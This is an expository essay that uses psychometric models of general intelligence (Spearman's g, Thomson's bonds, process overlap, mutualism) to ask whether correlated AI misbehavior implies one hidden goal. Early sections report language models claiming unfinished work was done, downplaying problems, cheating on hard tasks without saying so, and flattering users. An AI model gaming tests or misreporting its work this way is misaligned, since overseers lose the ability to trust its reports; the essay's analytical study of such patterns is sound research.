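# Sampling, mutualism and network models as alternatives to a single goal behind correlated AI misbehavior

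## Positive correlations and the idea of one underlying cause

Correlated misbehavior is the tendency of AI systems that misbehave on one test to misbehave on others. One explanation is that such a system pursues a single hidden goal on every test. Psychologists found the same kind of pattern in people at the start of the twentieth century. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and many psychologists attributed this to one underlying quantity, general intelligence. Others have since worked out mechanisms that produce the same pattern without one underlying cause. The mathematics does not depend on who or what takes the tests, so it also applies to language models.

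Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes his work with Anthropic's language models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They played down problems in their write-ups. On very difficult tasks they quite commonly cheated, and did not make the cheating clear. If such a model also flatters its users, as language models commonly do, an observer will easily conclude that it has one goal, to look successful, and that the flattery, cheating and hidden errors are all means to that end.

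Greenblatt considered this reading and called the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". But he suspected that much of the behavior, perhaps most of it, came from a jumble of motivations and rules of thumb that had worked well in training, rather than from a single coherent notion of success. The observations are compatible with both views.

### Correlation and the positive manifold

Correlation is a property of a group, so finding three faults in one model does not establish it. An evaluator has to test many models, or many versions of one model, and see whether those that flatter more also game tests more. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r. To calculate it, the evaluator rescales each set of scores so that the average is 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1, then multiplies each model's two rescaled scores together and averages the products.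 If models that are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other, r is positive. When each model's two scores are plotted as a point, r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if the best-fitting straight line is flat.

With more than two tests, the correlations go into a square table called a correlation matrix, which has one row and one column for each test. Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, printed an early example, from a preparatory school where he had compared the pupils' ranks in four subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two tones apart:

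| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1 |

All fifteen pairs correlate positively. Psychologists call a set of measures a positive manifold when all or nearly all pairs correlate positively. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that the positive manifold in mental tests appears in many populations and hardly depends on which tasks the tests contain.

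### Spearman's common-cause model

Spearman noticed more in his table than the plus signs. Off the diagonal, the numbers fall from left to right and from top to bottom, apart from a few ties and one small rise (mathematics correlates at 0.45 with pitch but at 0.51 with music). A subject which correlates strongly with one of the others therefore tends to correlate strongly with the rest. He called this a hierarchy and explained it with a single common quantity, for which the usual symbol is g. In modern notation, the score on test i is

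xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

where λᵢ is the loading of the test, meaning the strength of its tie to g, and sᵢ is a specific part that belongs to that test alone and includes measurement error. The specific parts do not correlate with g or with one another. Nobody observes g directly. It is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from the measures it is supposed to explain, and a model in which one latent variable produces all the correlations is a common-cause model.

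The correlation between two tests follows in one step. Multiply xᵢ by xⱼ and average over the group. Every term with a specific part in it averages to zero, the average of g² is 1, and what remains is

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

So each correlation is the product of two loadings. Among pupils who all had the same g, the scores would not correlate at all.

This gives the model a consequence that anyone can check without knowing the loadings. Take four tests. The product r₁₂r₃₄ equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, and so do r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃, since each of them uses every loading once. The differences between these products must therefore vanish:

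rᵢⱼrₖₗ − rᵢₖrⱼₗ = 0

Statisticians call such expressions tetrad differences. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so there are two independent conditions that the data could violate.

For an invented example, suppose that a large group of language models takes four tests, on which a higher score means more misbehavior, and that one common cause has loadings of 0.9 on flattery, 0.8 on overselling finished work, 0.7 on gaming tests and 0.6 on hiding errors. The correlations are then:

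| | Flattery | Overselling | Gaming tests | Hiding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Overselling | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gaming tests | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Hiding errors | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

All three products equal 0.3024 (0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56), so the tetrad differences are exactly zero. An evaluator with only the table could recover the loadings. For flattery, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 gives a squared loading of 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that comes from g, which is 81% for flattery and 36% for hiding errors.

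The table would still be a positive manifold if flattery and overselling correlated at 0.7, gaming tests and hiding errors also correlated at 0.7, and every other pair correlated at 0.3. But 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, and no choice of loadings on a single g can produce that difference of 0.40. Something else must link the two behaviors in each pair that correlates at 0.7.

Spearman's figures are close to the first case. For Classics, French, English and music, the three products are 0.423, 0.445 and 0.422. With mathematics in place of music, they are 0.531, 0.523 and 0.469, which is a looser fit. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left the psychological nature of this function to later research.

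Spearman's conclusion has not held up well, for two reasons given by the statistician Cosma Shalizi in *Factor Models* (2016). First, larger and more varied batteries of mental tests violated the tetrad equations by more than sampling error could explain, and psychologists responded by adding factors to the model. Second, although a clear failure of the equations rules out a single common cause of Spearman's kind, the equations would not establish one even if they held everywhere, because other models imply them too. As early as 1914, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice and playing cards to make up scores that had no general cause but looked as if they had one.

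### Why a general factor always appears

Later researchers mostly relied on a weaker sign than the tetrads. They looked for a general factor, the single statistical dimension that best summarizes a positive manifold, and took its presence, or the share of the variance it accounts for, as evidence of an underlying cause. But every set of positively correlated measures has a general factor, so finding one adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves.

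The reason is easiest to see in principal component analysis, the simplest method of this family. The method combines the test scores into one weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with the weights chosen to maximize the sum's variance while their squares add up to 1. This variance is the total of all the products wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ. Because every rᵢⱼ is positive, pairs of weights with opposite signs subtract from the total, and making all the weights positive turns those subtractions into additions. The best weights therefore share one sign, and every test correlates positively with the resulting sum.

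The general result, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, is that a square matrix of positive numbers has one largest eigenvalue, whose eigenvector has only positive entries. For a correlation matrix, this eigenvector is the set of best weights and the eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum. Factor analysis first lowers the numbers on the diagonal to set aside the variance specific to each test, but the theorem still applies.

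A single common cause could not have produced the data in the second invented table above, yet a weighted sum of the four tests accounts for 57.5% of the total variance. The best weights are equal, and each test correlates with the sum at 0.76. An evaluator who looked only at these figures would report a strong general factor.

The theorem leaves open how large the general factor will be. Shalizi's earlier essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), explores this by simulation. He drew the correlations among five variables at random between 0 and 1 and discarded any table that could not be a valid correlation matrix. From each remaining table, he generated scores for 1,000 imaginary test-takers and fitted a single factor to them. Over a thousand such tables, the factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. For real intelligence tests,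 he estimates that g typically accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the variance, and often for around a third.

In one of these random tables, the correlations ran from 0.002 to 0.823, and one factor accounted for 56% of the variance. When Shalizi dropped the variable that fitted worst, as a test designer might, the share rose to 68%. Yet a formal test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that one factor could explain the full set of correlations. For instance, the loadings of variables 1 and 5 implied a correlation of 0.52, but the actual correlation was 0.24.

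The 47% depends on the range of the random numbers. When Shalizi drew the correlations between 0 and 0.5 instead, the average share fell to 29%. This is expected, because if all the tests correlate equally at some value r, every squared loading equals r, and so does the factor's share of the variance. The share therefore roughly restates how strong the correlations are on average. It is still a useful summary, and a positive manifold among real measures still needs an explanation. The statistician David Bartholomew, quoted by van der Maas and colleagues, held that positive correlations make a prima facie case for a latent variable, but that some other mechanism could have produced them.

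### From a common cause to a goal

Anyone who infers a hidden goal from correlated misbehavior makes three claims, which people often treat as one. The first is that the scores correlate, which is a claim about data that enough testing will settle. The second is that one variable causes the correlation, which implies that an intervention changing only that variable would change all the scores. The third is that this variable is a goal, which is a further claim about what kind of thing it is and where it is located.

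A general factor can accurately describe the correlations among test scores even if no single cause produces them. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish g as a result of factor analysis, which they regard as well established, from g as a psychological or biological quantity in people, which is much more controversial. The two also differ mathematically. A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores, so anyone can calculate it from them, and it changes when the set of tests changes. Spearman's g is a separate variable that the scores do not determine, even if his model is true. Four tests, for example, give four equations with five unknowns, which are g and the part of each score specific to that test.

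Correlated traits can also have a common cause that is not a goal. *g, a Statistical Myth* imagines three mental skills that sit in separate parts of the brain, depend on separate genes and do not help one another. They could still correlate, because good nutrition and good schooling raise all three, and the general factor would then measure the quality of a child's upbringing. Training could play the same role in language models. Greenblatt attributes most of the misbehavior he saw to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the graders of hard-to-check work rewarded the wrong things. A careless grader could teach a model to flatter, to oversell and to hide errors as three separate habits. If some developers had careless graders and others had strict ones, models would have all three faults or none, and the faults would correlate across models even though nothing inside any model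 united them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a general factor in the alignment scores of 24 models and allows that similar training across objectives might have produced it.

The single-goal hypothesis is the claim that one internal representation of a desired outcome drives a system's misbehavior across many tasks. Under this hypothesis, the common cause is present inside the system when it acts, and the system selects its behavior for its consequences. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), describe a motivation toward some outcome X as a pattern that "votes for actions that it believes will lead to X". They use this only to model a system's inputs and outputs, whereas under the single-goal hypothesis the representation exists. A heuristic, by contrast, is a learned rule that ties a cue to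 a response without representing any outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a circuit that makes a robot grab trash whenever it appears near the center of the robot's view.

The two differ in how behavior changes when its consequences change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its behavior had different effects. A rock blocking a stream would not. Suppose a model learns that its new grader penalizes flattery and rewards frank admission of mistakes. A model that flattered in order to look successful should stop flattering and start admitting mistakes, while one that flattered from habit should continue, at least until further training removes the habit.

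A goal does not quite behave like the general factor in Spearman's equation, which has fixed positive loadings and so always pushes all the scores in the same direction. The effect of a goal on a behavior depends on whether the behavior serves it, so the same goal can make a model hide errors more in one setting and less in another. A goal can also make two faults correlate negatively within one setting. If the goal is approval, for example, a model that has already won it by flattery has less reason to cheat. A positive manifold is therefore neither sufficient evidence of a single goal nor a strictly necessary consequence of one.

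The distinction matters most for predicting behavior in situations that training did not cover. Mallen's follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), observes that a system which seeks reward as such and a system with a patchwork of narrower aims, such as pleasing the user and hard-coding the answers to test cases, can behave identically in training. A capable reward-seeker would find new ways to get reward. The patchwork system would be unlikely to pursue new strategies competently, because each of its aims fits only the training situations that produced it.

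Even in very simple settings, it is hard to tell whether a system is pursuing an outcome or responding to a cue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that no established method can reliably attribute goals to AI agents. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grid mazes toward a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time, as a goal-directed system should. When they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. The same model therefore both pursued an outcome and responded to a cue on nearly the same task. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers must examine a model's internal representations as well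 as its behavior.

Three mechanisms can produce a positive manifold without a common cause, whether a goal or something else. In a sampling model, measures correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent causes. In mutualism, traits start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others grow. In a network model, the measured behaviors influence one another directly. For example, cheating on a test can lead a model to conceal what it did.

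## Thomson's sampling model: overlapping sets of small causes

Thomson developed the sampling model in answer to Spearman. None of the model's small causes, which he later called bonds, has to contribute to every test.

Spearman and Thomson both accepted that each test has its own specific factors and that group factors run through some tests but not all. They disagreed about whether one factor also runs through every test. Spearman argued that group factors alone could not produce the hierarchy he had found, because tests that shared a group factor would correlate highly with one another and hardly at all with the rest. The high correlations would then form separate blocks, much as in the invented table where flattery correlated with overselling and gaming tests correlated with hiding errors.

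Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replied that Spearman had tacitly assumed that group factors do not overlap. If tests a, b and c share one factor, and c, d and e share another, then c correlates with all the others. With enough such overlaps, the blocks disappear.

### The dice experiment

Thomson made his argument with dice to avoid psychological controversy. Each test score is the total of several dice. Some dice count toward more than one test, and each of these is thrown once and added to the total of every test that shares it.

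The correlation depends only on how many dice the tests have and how many they share. Say that test i has nᵢ dice, test j has nⱼ, and nᵢⱼ of them are common to both. Each die has the same variance, v, and the dice are independent, so the variance of the first score is nᵢv and that of the second is nⱼv. The covariance is the average product of the two scores' distances from their means. Only the common dice contribute to it, because every other pairing averages to zero, so it equals nᵢⱼv. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

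rᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼv / √(nᵢv × nⱼv) = nᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ)

The variance v cancels, so the result holds for coins or any other independent causes of equal weight. If two tests have the same number of dice, their correlation is the fraction of dice they share.

Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 each counted toward only one test. The other 36 were group factors, which each counted toward two to five tests, and only three of them counted toward five. Test d had 20 dice, test e had 21, and five were common to both, so the correlation between the two tests was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244.

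For comparison, he calculated the correlations for ten other tests that did have a general factor, made up of 19 dice common to all of them. In this set, the correlation between d and e was 0.236. Across all pairs, the two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to bring the sampling error down to that level.

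He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times to produce marks for a class of 36 imaginary boys. They applied Spearman's own criterion, which compares the columns of the correlation table. A single general factor makes any two columns proportional, so the correlation between them should be 1 after a correction for sampling error. Spearman expected group factors to give an average of zero or less. Only four pairs of columns had correlations large enough for the criterion to apply. The average corrected correlation for these pairs was 1.04 (the correction can push the figure above 1), and a stricter version of the criterion gave 1.01. Anyone who did not know how Thomson had made the scores would have taken them as further evidence for a general factor.

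Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. He wrote that its existence was "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors. He also did not suggest that psychological factors, if they exist, add up like dice.

### Bonds drawn at random

Thomson had chosen the overlaps in his experiment to produce a hierarchy. In a closing note he accepted that the arrangement was not random, but said his argument required only that such arrangements were possible. But if a hierarchy required careful planning, it would be surprising to find one in real test scores. His follow-up paper, *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* (1919), therefore treated the matter as a general question in probability. Tredoux (2025), in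 *A Gaggle of g's*, quotes his eventual view that "hierarchical order is the natural order" when chance determines which bonds contribute to which tests.

The reasoning takes only a few lines. Suppose that there are N independent bonds with equal variance, and that test i uses each bond with probability pᵢ. Thomson called this probability the richness of the test. On average, test i uses Npᵢ bonds and test j uses Npⱼ. If the two tests draw their bonds independently, a given bond is in both with probability pᵢpⱼ, so the expected overlap is Npᵢpⱼ. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives

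rᵢⱼ ≈ Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

Each correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each test. Spearman derived the same pattern from a single common cause, with the loading λᵢ where this model has √pᵢ. The tetrad differences are also zero, because for any four tests the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ all equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄).

The first invented table of misbehavior scores, which came from one common cause with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, could therefore have come from bonds. Suppose there are 10,000 small causes, and flattery draws on 81% of them, overselling on 64%, gaming tests on 49% and hiding errors on 36%. Flattery and overselling then use 8,100 and 6,400 causes, with an expected 5,184 in common, so their correlation is 5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72, the same as before. The other five correlations also match. But the squared loading of 81% is now the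 share of the pool that flattery uses, rather than the share of the variance in flattery that came from g, as in Spearman's model.

The match is only approximate when the pool is small, because chance makes some overlaps larger than expected and others smaller. If each test draws a fixed number of bonds from a pool of 100, the correlation between gaming tests and hiding errors will typically differ from its expected value of 0.42 by about 0.06. With 10,000 bonds, it will typically differ by about 0.006. Shalizi's notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that with enough bonds the model can come arbitrarily close to the correlations of a factor model. In a large pool, it also makes little difference whether each test draws a fixed number of bonds or includes each one with a fixed probability.

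Thomson's model assumes that every bond raises the score on each test that uses it, and this assumption matters a great deal. McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, dropped it. He simulated ten tests that depended on eight independent abilities, and gave each ability a random weight on each test, which could be negative. When the weights averaged zero, so that an ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the correlations also averaged zero. When the weights for each ability mostly had the same sign, the correlations averaged up to 0.72. In that last case, a standard analysis found a single component in 90 of 100 simulated tables, although there were always eight abilities.

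McFarland found that a single general ability, too, produces a positive manifold only if it affects the tests in a consistent direction. For language models, this means the small causes must tend to raise or lower different kinds of misbehavior together. A cause that made a model flatter more but cheat less would reduce the correlation between flattery and cheating.

### A simulation with 2,766 abilities

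In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi tested Thomson's idea by simulating 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence scale. Each test used a random number of abilities, between 1 and 500, from a common pool of 500, plus between 1 and 500 abilities that no other test used. The first run had 2,766 abilities, all independent and equally variable. Only three contributed to all 11 tests, while every test used at least 232. Shalizi gave 1,000 imaginary people random values for all the abilities, added up the relevant values to get each test score, and included a little measurement error.

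A single factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. A formal test did not reject the hypothesis that one factor was enough to explain the correlations (p = 0.709). When Shalizi repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random draws, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average, so the share in the first run was unusually high.

The overlap formula explains these loadings. If test i draws sᵢ abilities from the pool of 500 and test j draws sⱼ, they share sᵢsⱼ/500 of them on average. Dividing by √(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ also count the abilities that belong to one test alone, gives the correlation. This is again a product of two numbers, one for each test, and the loading of test i is sᵢ / √(500nᵢ). The first test used 506 abilities, 478 of them from the pool, so its predicted loading is 0.95, compared with 0.955 in the factor analysis.

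Shalizi did not offer this model as a serious account of how people think. He thought its main defect was that it fit one factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the formal test that his artificial scores passed. Real batteries contain clusters of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones, that correlate more strongly with one another than a single factor allows. Purely random sampling from one pool produces no such clusters, so a realistic sampling model needs some structure in the pool.

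### Bartholomew's bonds model

Bartholomew, the statistician who held that positive correlations make a prima facie case for a latent variable, also did the most to revive Thomson's alternative. His version of the bonds model, in matrix form, is t = Wa, where a lists a person's values on all the bonds, W is a table of ones and zeros that records which test uses which bond, and t lists the resulting test scores. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, argued that a model of this kind could compete with Spearman's on equal terms, both biologically and statistically.

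It was still unclear how to use the model to measure a person's ability. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) supplied a method and software for fitting the model to test scores, and tried the method on two data sets. The method estimates a person's mental capacity, or the power of the brain, which plays a similar role to g but is not equivalent to it. People with more bonds have greater capacity. The model also allows the brain to make several passes through the test items. Data that would lead a factor analyst to add a second dimension of ability can then indicate a second characteristic of the items instead.

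Allowing people to have different numbers of bonds dealt with an objection Spearman made in 1927. He had argued that Thomson's theory left no room for differences between individuals, apparently because he thought it required everyone to have the same number of bonds. Thomson replied that people could differ in the number or quality of their bonds, but he did not work this out in detail.

### Process overlap theory

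Even the modern bonds model does not identify any of the bonds with a mental process, so it gives no reason other than chance why two particular tests should overlap. The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to fill this gap with process overlap theory. They conclude from it that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect one underlying general ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019).

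The processes in their theory are not interchangeable. Some belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial thinking. Others are executive attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, filtering out distractions and suppressing a habitual response. Tests in every domain draw on executive processes, but no single process is needed for every item.

The way processes combine is also different. In Thomson's model they simply add up, so a strength anywhere makes up for a weakness anywhere else. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, use an equation in which this is true only within a domain. In the version they simulated, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

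P = 1 / (1 + e^−(G − b)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(S − c))

where G is the person's standardized total on the executive processes that the item uses, S is the total on its domain-specific processes, and b and c are the difficulties of the two parts. A person with average totals who meets an item of average difficulty has all four quantities at zero, and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the person's verbal processes were three standard deviations above average, the probability on a verbal item would rise to 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. It could never exceed 0.5 without better executive processes, however good the verbal ones became. Executive attention is thus a bottleneck for performance in all domains.

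Conway and colleagues gave each of 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes, 50 for each of four domains: verbal, spatial, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and executive attention. Each simulated person took nine 100-item tests, three for each domain except executive attention. On average, a verbal or spatial item used 14 processes from its own domain and six executive ones, while a fluid reasoning item used six from its own domain and 14 executive ones.

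The simulated scores closely fitted the structure psychologists commonly find in real scores, in which verbal, spatial and fluid abilities are separate factors that all correlate with a higher-order g. As in Shalizi's simulation, none of the causes corresponded to g. But here the scores also formed clusters, which purely random sampling does not produce.

The simulation shows that the theory could work, but the evidence from real people is weaker. Conway and colleagues expected several executive processes to make separate contributions to g. In the simulation, tests of three such processes each did so, and together they accounted for 48% of the variance in g. They then reanalyzed three earlier studies of real people, which had measured three comparable functions. Only one of these functions accounted for any variance in g that the others did not. Conway and colleagues attribute this largely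 to methodological problems in the earlier studies. That may be right, but these data still don't support the prediction.

### The objections of Jensen and Eysenck

Intelligence researchers never widely accepted sampling theory. Van der Maas and colleagues attribute this to three objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both prominent defenders of g.

Jensen and Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. This is a problem for the simplest version of the model, in which all bonds come from one pool and a test's loading reflects how many it uses, so only complex tests should have high loadings. If tests also have specific bonds, the loading depends on how much of the score comes from the common pool. In Shalizi's simulation, a test that used 358 abilities had a loading of 0.76, while one that used 751 had a loading of 0.43 because most of those abilities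 were specific to that test. The number of processes doesn't determine the loading in process overlap theory either. Its simulated fluid reasoning items used 20 processes on average, just like the verbal and spatial items, but fluid reasoning had the strongest tie to g because more of its processes were executive. A narrow test could therefore have a high loading if it relied heavily on executive attention.

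Another difficulty is explaining which tests correlate with which. Tests that seem unrelated, such as searching a visual display and searching a memorized list, can correlate highly. Yet forward and backward digit span, in which people repeat a series of digits in the original or the reverse order, correlate only modestly. One possible reply is that tests that look alike may use different processes. Repeating digits backward, for instance, requires rearranging them as well as remembering them. This reply requires a theory of which processes each test uses. Someone who thinks that tests sample bonds purely at random can't use it, because the correlation between two tests then depends only on their richness. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, mention that Kovacs and Conway claim to predict specific patterns of correlations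 in this way. They also doubt whether the empirical claims behind all three objections are robust.

The remaining objection is that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and leaves others intact. If every test draws on bonds from all over the brain, damage anywhere should impair performance on most tests. The objection counts against Thomson's own interpretation of his model. According to *g, a Statistical Myth*, he thought of bonds as something like neural pathways and believed, as many neuroscientists of his day did, that the brain had little localization of function.

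But the mathematics does not require bonds to be spread evenly through the brain. If they are specialized modules in different places, a local injury will destroy some of them and impair only the tests that use them. In Thomson's original experiment, 109 of the 145 dice each counted toward only one test, so removing any one of them would have left the other nine scores unchanged. Shalizi regards evidence of specialized modules as favoring a picture like Thomson's over a single general factor. Specific impairments are at least as hard to reconcile with one quantity driving performance on all tests, unless the damage affects only the part of a score specific to one test.

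These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Thomson's result was striking because chance alone seemed to produce the hierarchy. A defender who adds specific bonds, executive processes and specialized modules can account for many more findings, but needs independent evidence about which processes each test uses. Without that evidence, the defender could explain almost any pattern of correlations after the fact by choosing suitable overlaps. According to Tredoux, Jensen considered the theory too vague to be directly falsifiable.

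### Is the sum of the bonds a kind of g?

Tredoux's main criticism is that Thomson did not remove general ability. In the random version of the model, any bond can contribute to any test, and always helps when it does, so Tredoux describes the pool of bonds as general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". He also denies that chance explains the hierarchy, because the correlations depend on the richness of each test, which Thomson assumed from the start and which plays the same role as a loading on g.

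Let G be the sum of all N bonds. Every bond in test i is also in G, so by the dice formula the correlation between the test and G is nᵢ / √(nᵢN) = √(nᵢ/N) = √pᵢ, which is the test's loading. The correlation between two tests is √pᵢ × √pⱼ, the product of their correlations with G, so no correlation between them remains once G is held constant. The sum of the bonds therefore has the statistical properties of Spearman's g.

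G does not have the same causal properties as a common cause. In the example of 10,000 small causes of misbehavior, each with a variance of 1, G has a standard deviation of 100. Flattery uses 8,100 of the causes. If someone slightly strengthens the other 1,900, enough to raise G by one standard deviation, then on average overselling rises by 0.8 standard deviations, gaming tests by 0.7 and hiding errors by 0.6, the same as if a common cause had increased. But flattery does not change, whereas a common cause would have raised it by 0.9. The effect of a change in G depends on which causes have changed, and two people or systems with the same G can differ in nearly all of them.

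Thomson gave a similar answer in 1949. He meant that the causes behind the factors were "an inextricable tangle", and he complained that critics took him to mean only that g was composite. Researchers sometimes explain the distinction by comparing thermometers with an economic index. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, but an economic index only summarizes how companies are doing and does not cause their success. On the sampling view, g is like the index. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a commentary on process overlap theory, suggests as a compromise that g might be a summary at the level of biology and still probably be a cause at the level of psychology.

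The objection is stronger against versions of the model in which people differ in their total number of bonds. If every test uses a fixed fraction of a person's bonds, someone with more bonds will tend to score higher on all the tests. The number of bonds is then a common cause in the ordinary sense, even though the bonds themselves are separate. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary's model allows for these differences, so unlike Thomson's dice model, it does not rule out a general cause.

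Tredoux also asks how a mind would select the right bonds for a task, divide the work among them and combine the results. Thomson had no answer and did not think he needed one, because a bond was only "some very simple aspect of the causal background". In a language model, the bonds might be circuits, which researchers can at least look for.

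## Mutualism: traits that strengthen one another as they develop

In mutualism, traits help one another grow, so someone who gets ahead in one tends to get ahead in the others. Each test can measure a single trait, without the overlapping causes that Thomson's model needs. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation of the positive manifold in 2006. In one of their examples, a good short-term memory helps a child develop better problem-solving strategies, which then let the child use memory more efficiently.

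The mathematics of the mutualism model comes from ecology. Suppose that some lakes do better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of plants and fish. A factor analysis would find a general factor for lakes, but interactions between the parts of each ecosystem could make the measures correlate without any single underlying quantity. Training could produce correlated misbehavior in language models in a similar way if, for example, learning to flatter made a model quicker to learn to oversell its work.

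### The growth equation

The model follows a number of traits in one person. Trait i has level xᵢ, which changes over time at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other traits.

The first term describes how the trait grows by itself. While xᵢ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, at a rate set by aᵢ. As xᵢ approaches Kᵢ, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Kᵢ is therefore the level the trait would reach without help from other traits. Van der Maas and colleagues call it a limited resource, by which they mean mainly biological constraints, such as the size and speed of the neural system.

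The second term adds the growth due to other traits. The coupling Mᵢⱼ is how strongly trait j promotes the growth of trait i, and it can differ from Mⱼᵢ. People differ in their growth rates, limits and starting levels, but in the basic model they all have the same couplings.

Growth stops when the two terms cancel. Dividing both by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ gives Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = 0, or

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each trait ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. For all the traits together, this is x = K + Mx, where x and K are lists of levels and limits and M is the table of couplings. Solving for x gives the steady state:

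x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the identity matrix. The growth rates and starting levels have dropped out, so they affect how a person develops but not where the person ends up.

The inverse matrix equals I + M + M² + M³ and so on, as long as this sum converges. When the sum is applied to the traits' limits, the first term is each trait's own limit, the second adds the direct benefit from other traits, and the third adds the benefit that passes through one intermediate trait. A high limit for memory can therefore raise reasoning through vocabulary, even if memory has no direct effect on reasoning.

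If the limits are uncorrelated and have variances listed on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ, the covariance matrix of the final levels is

Σ = (I − M)⁻¹ Ψ [(I − M)⁻¹]ᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Two traits covary because the same limits have contributed to both.

### Sixteen traits with equal couplings

Van der Maas and colleagues mostly worked with 16 traits. Suppose that the limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that every coupling is 0.05. The steady state then simplifies to

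xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The divisor is the same for every trait, so it does not affect the correlations. Before dividing, a trait's own limit has weight 1.2 and each of the other 15 limits has weight 0.2. If each limit has a variance of 1, the variance of a trait is 1.2² + 15 × 0.2² = 2.04. The covariance of two traits is 1.04, because each trait's own limit contributes 1.2 × 0.2 and each of the remaining 14 limits contributes 0.2². The correlation is 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. With zero couplings, each trait reaches its own limit and the correlation is zero.

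For W traits that all have coupling c, the weight of 0.2 becomes q = c / (1 − (W − 1)c), and the correlation is

r = (2q + Wq²) / (1 + 2q + Wq²)

The table gives the results for 16 traits whose limits average 3, as in the published simulations.

| Coupling | Average final level | Correlation between traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.51 |
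| 0.06 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 0.065 | 120 | 0.99 |

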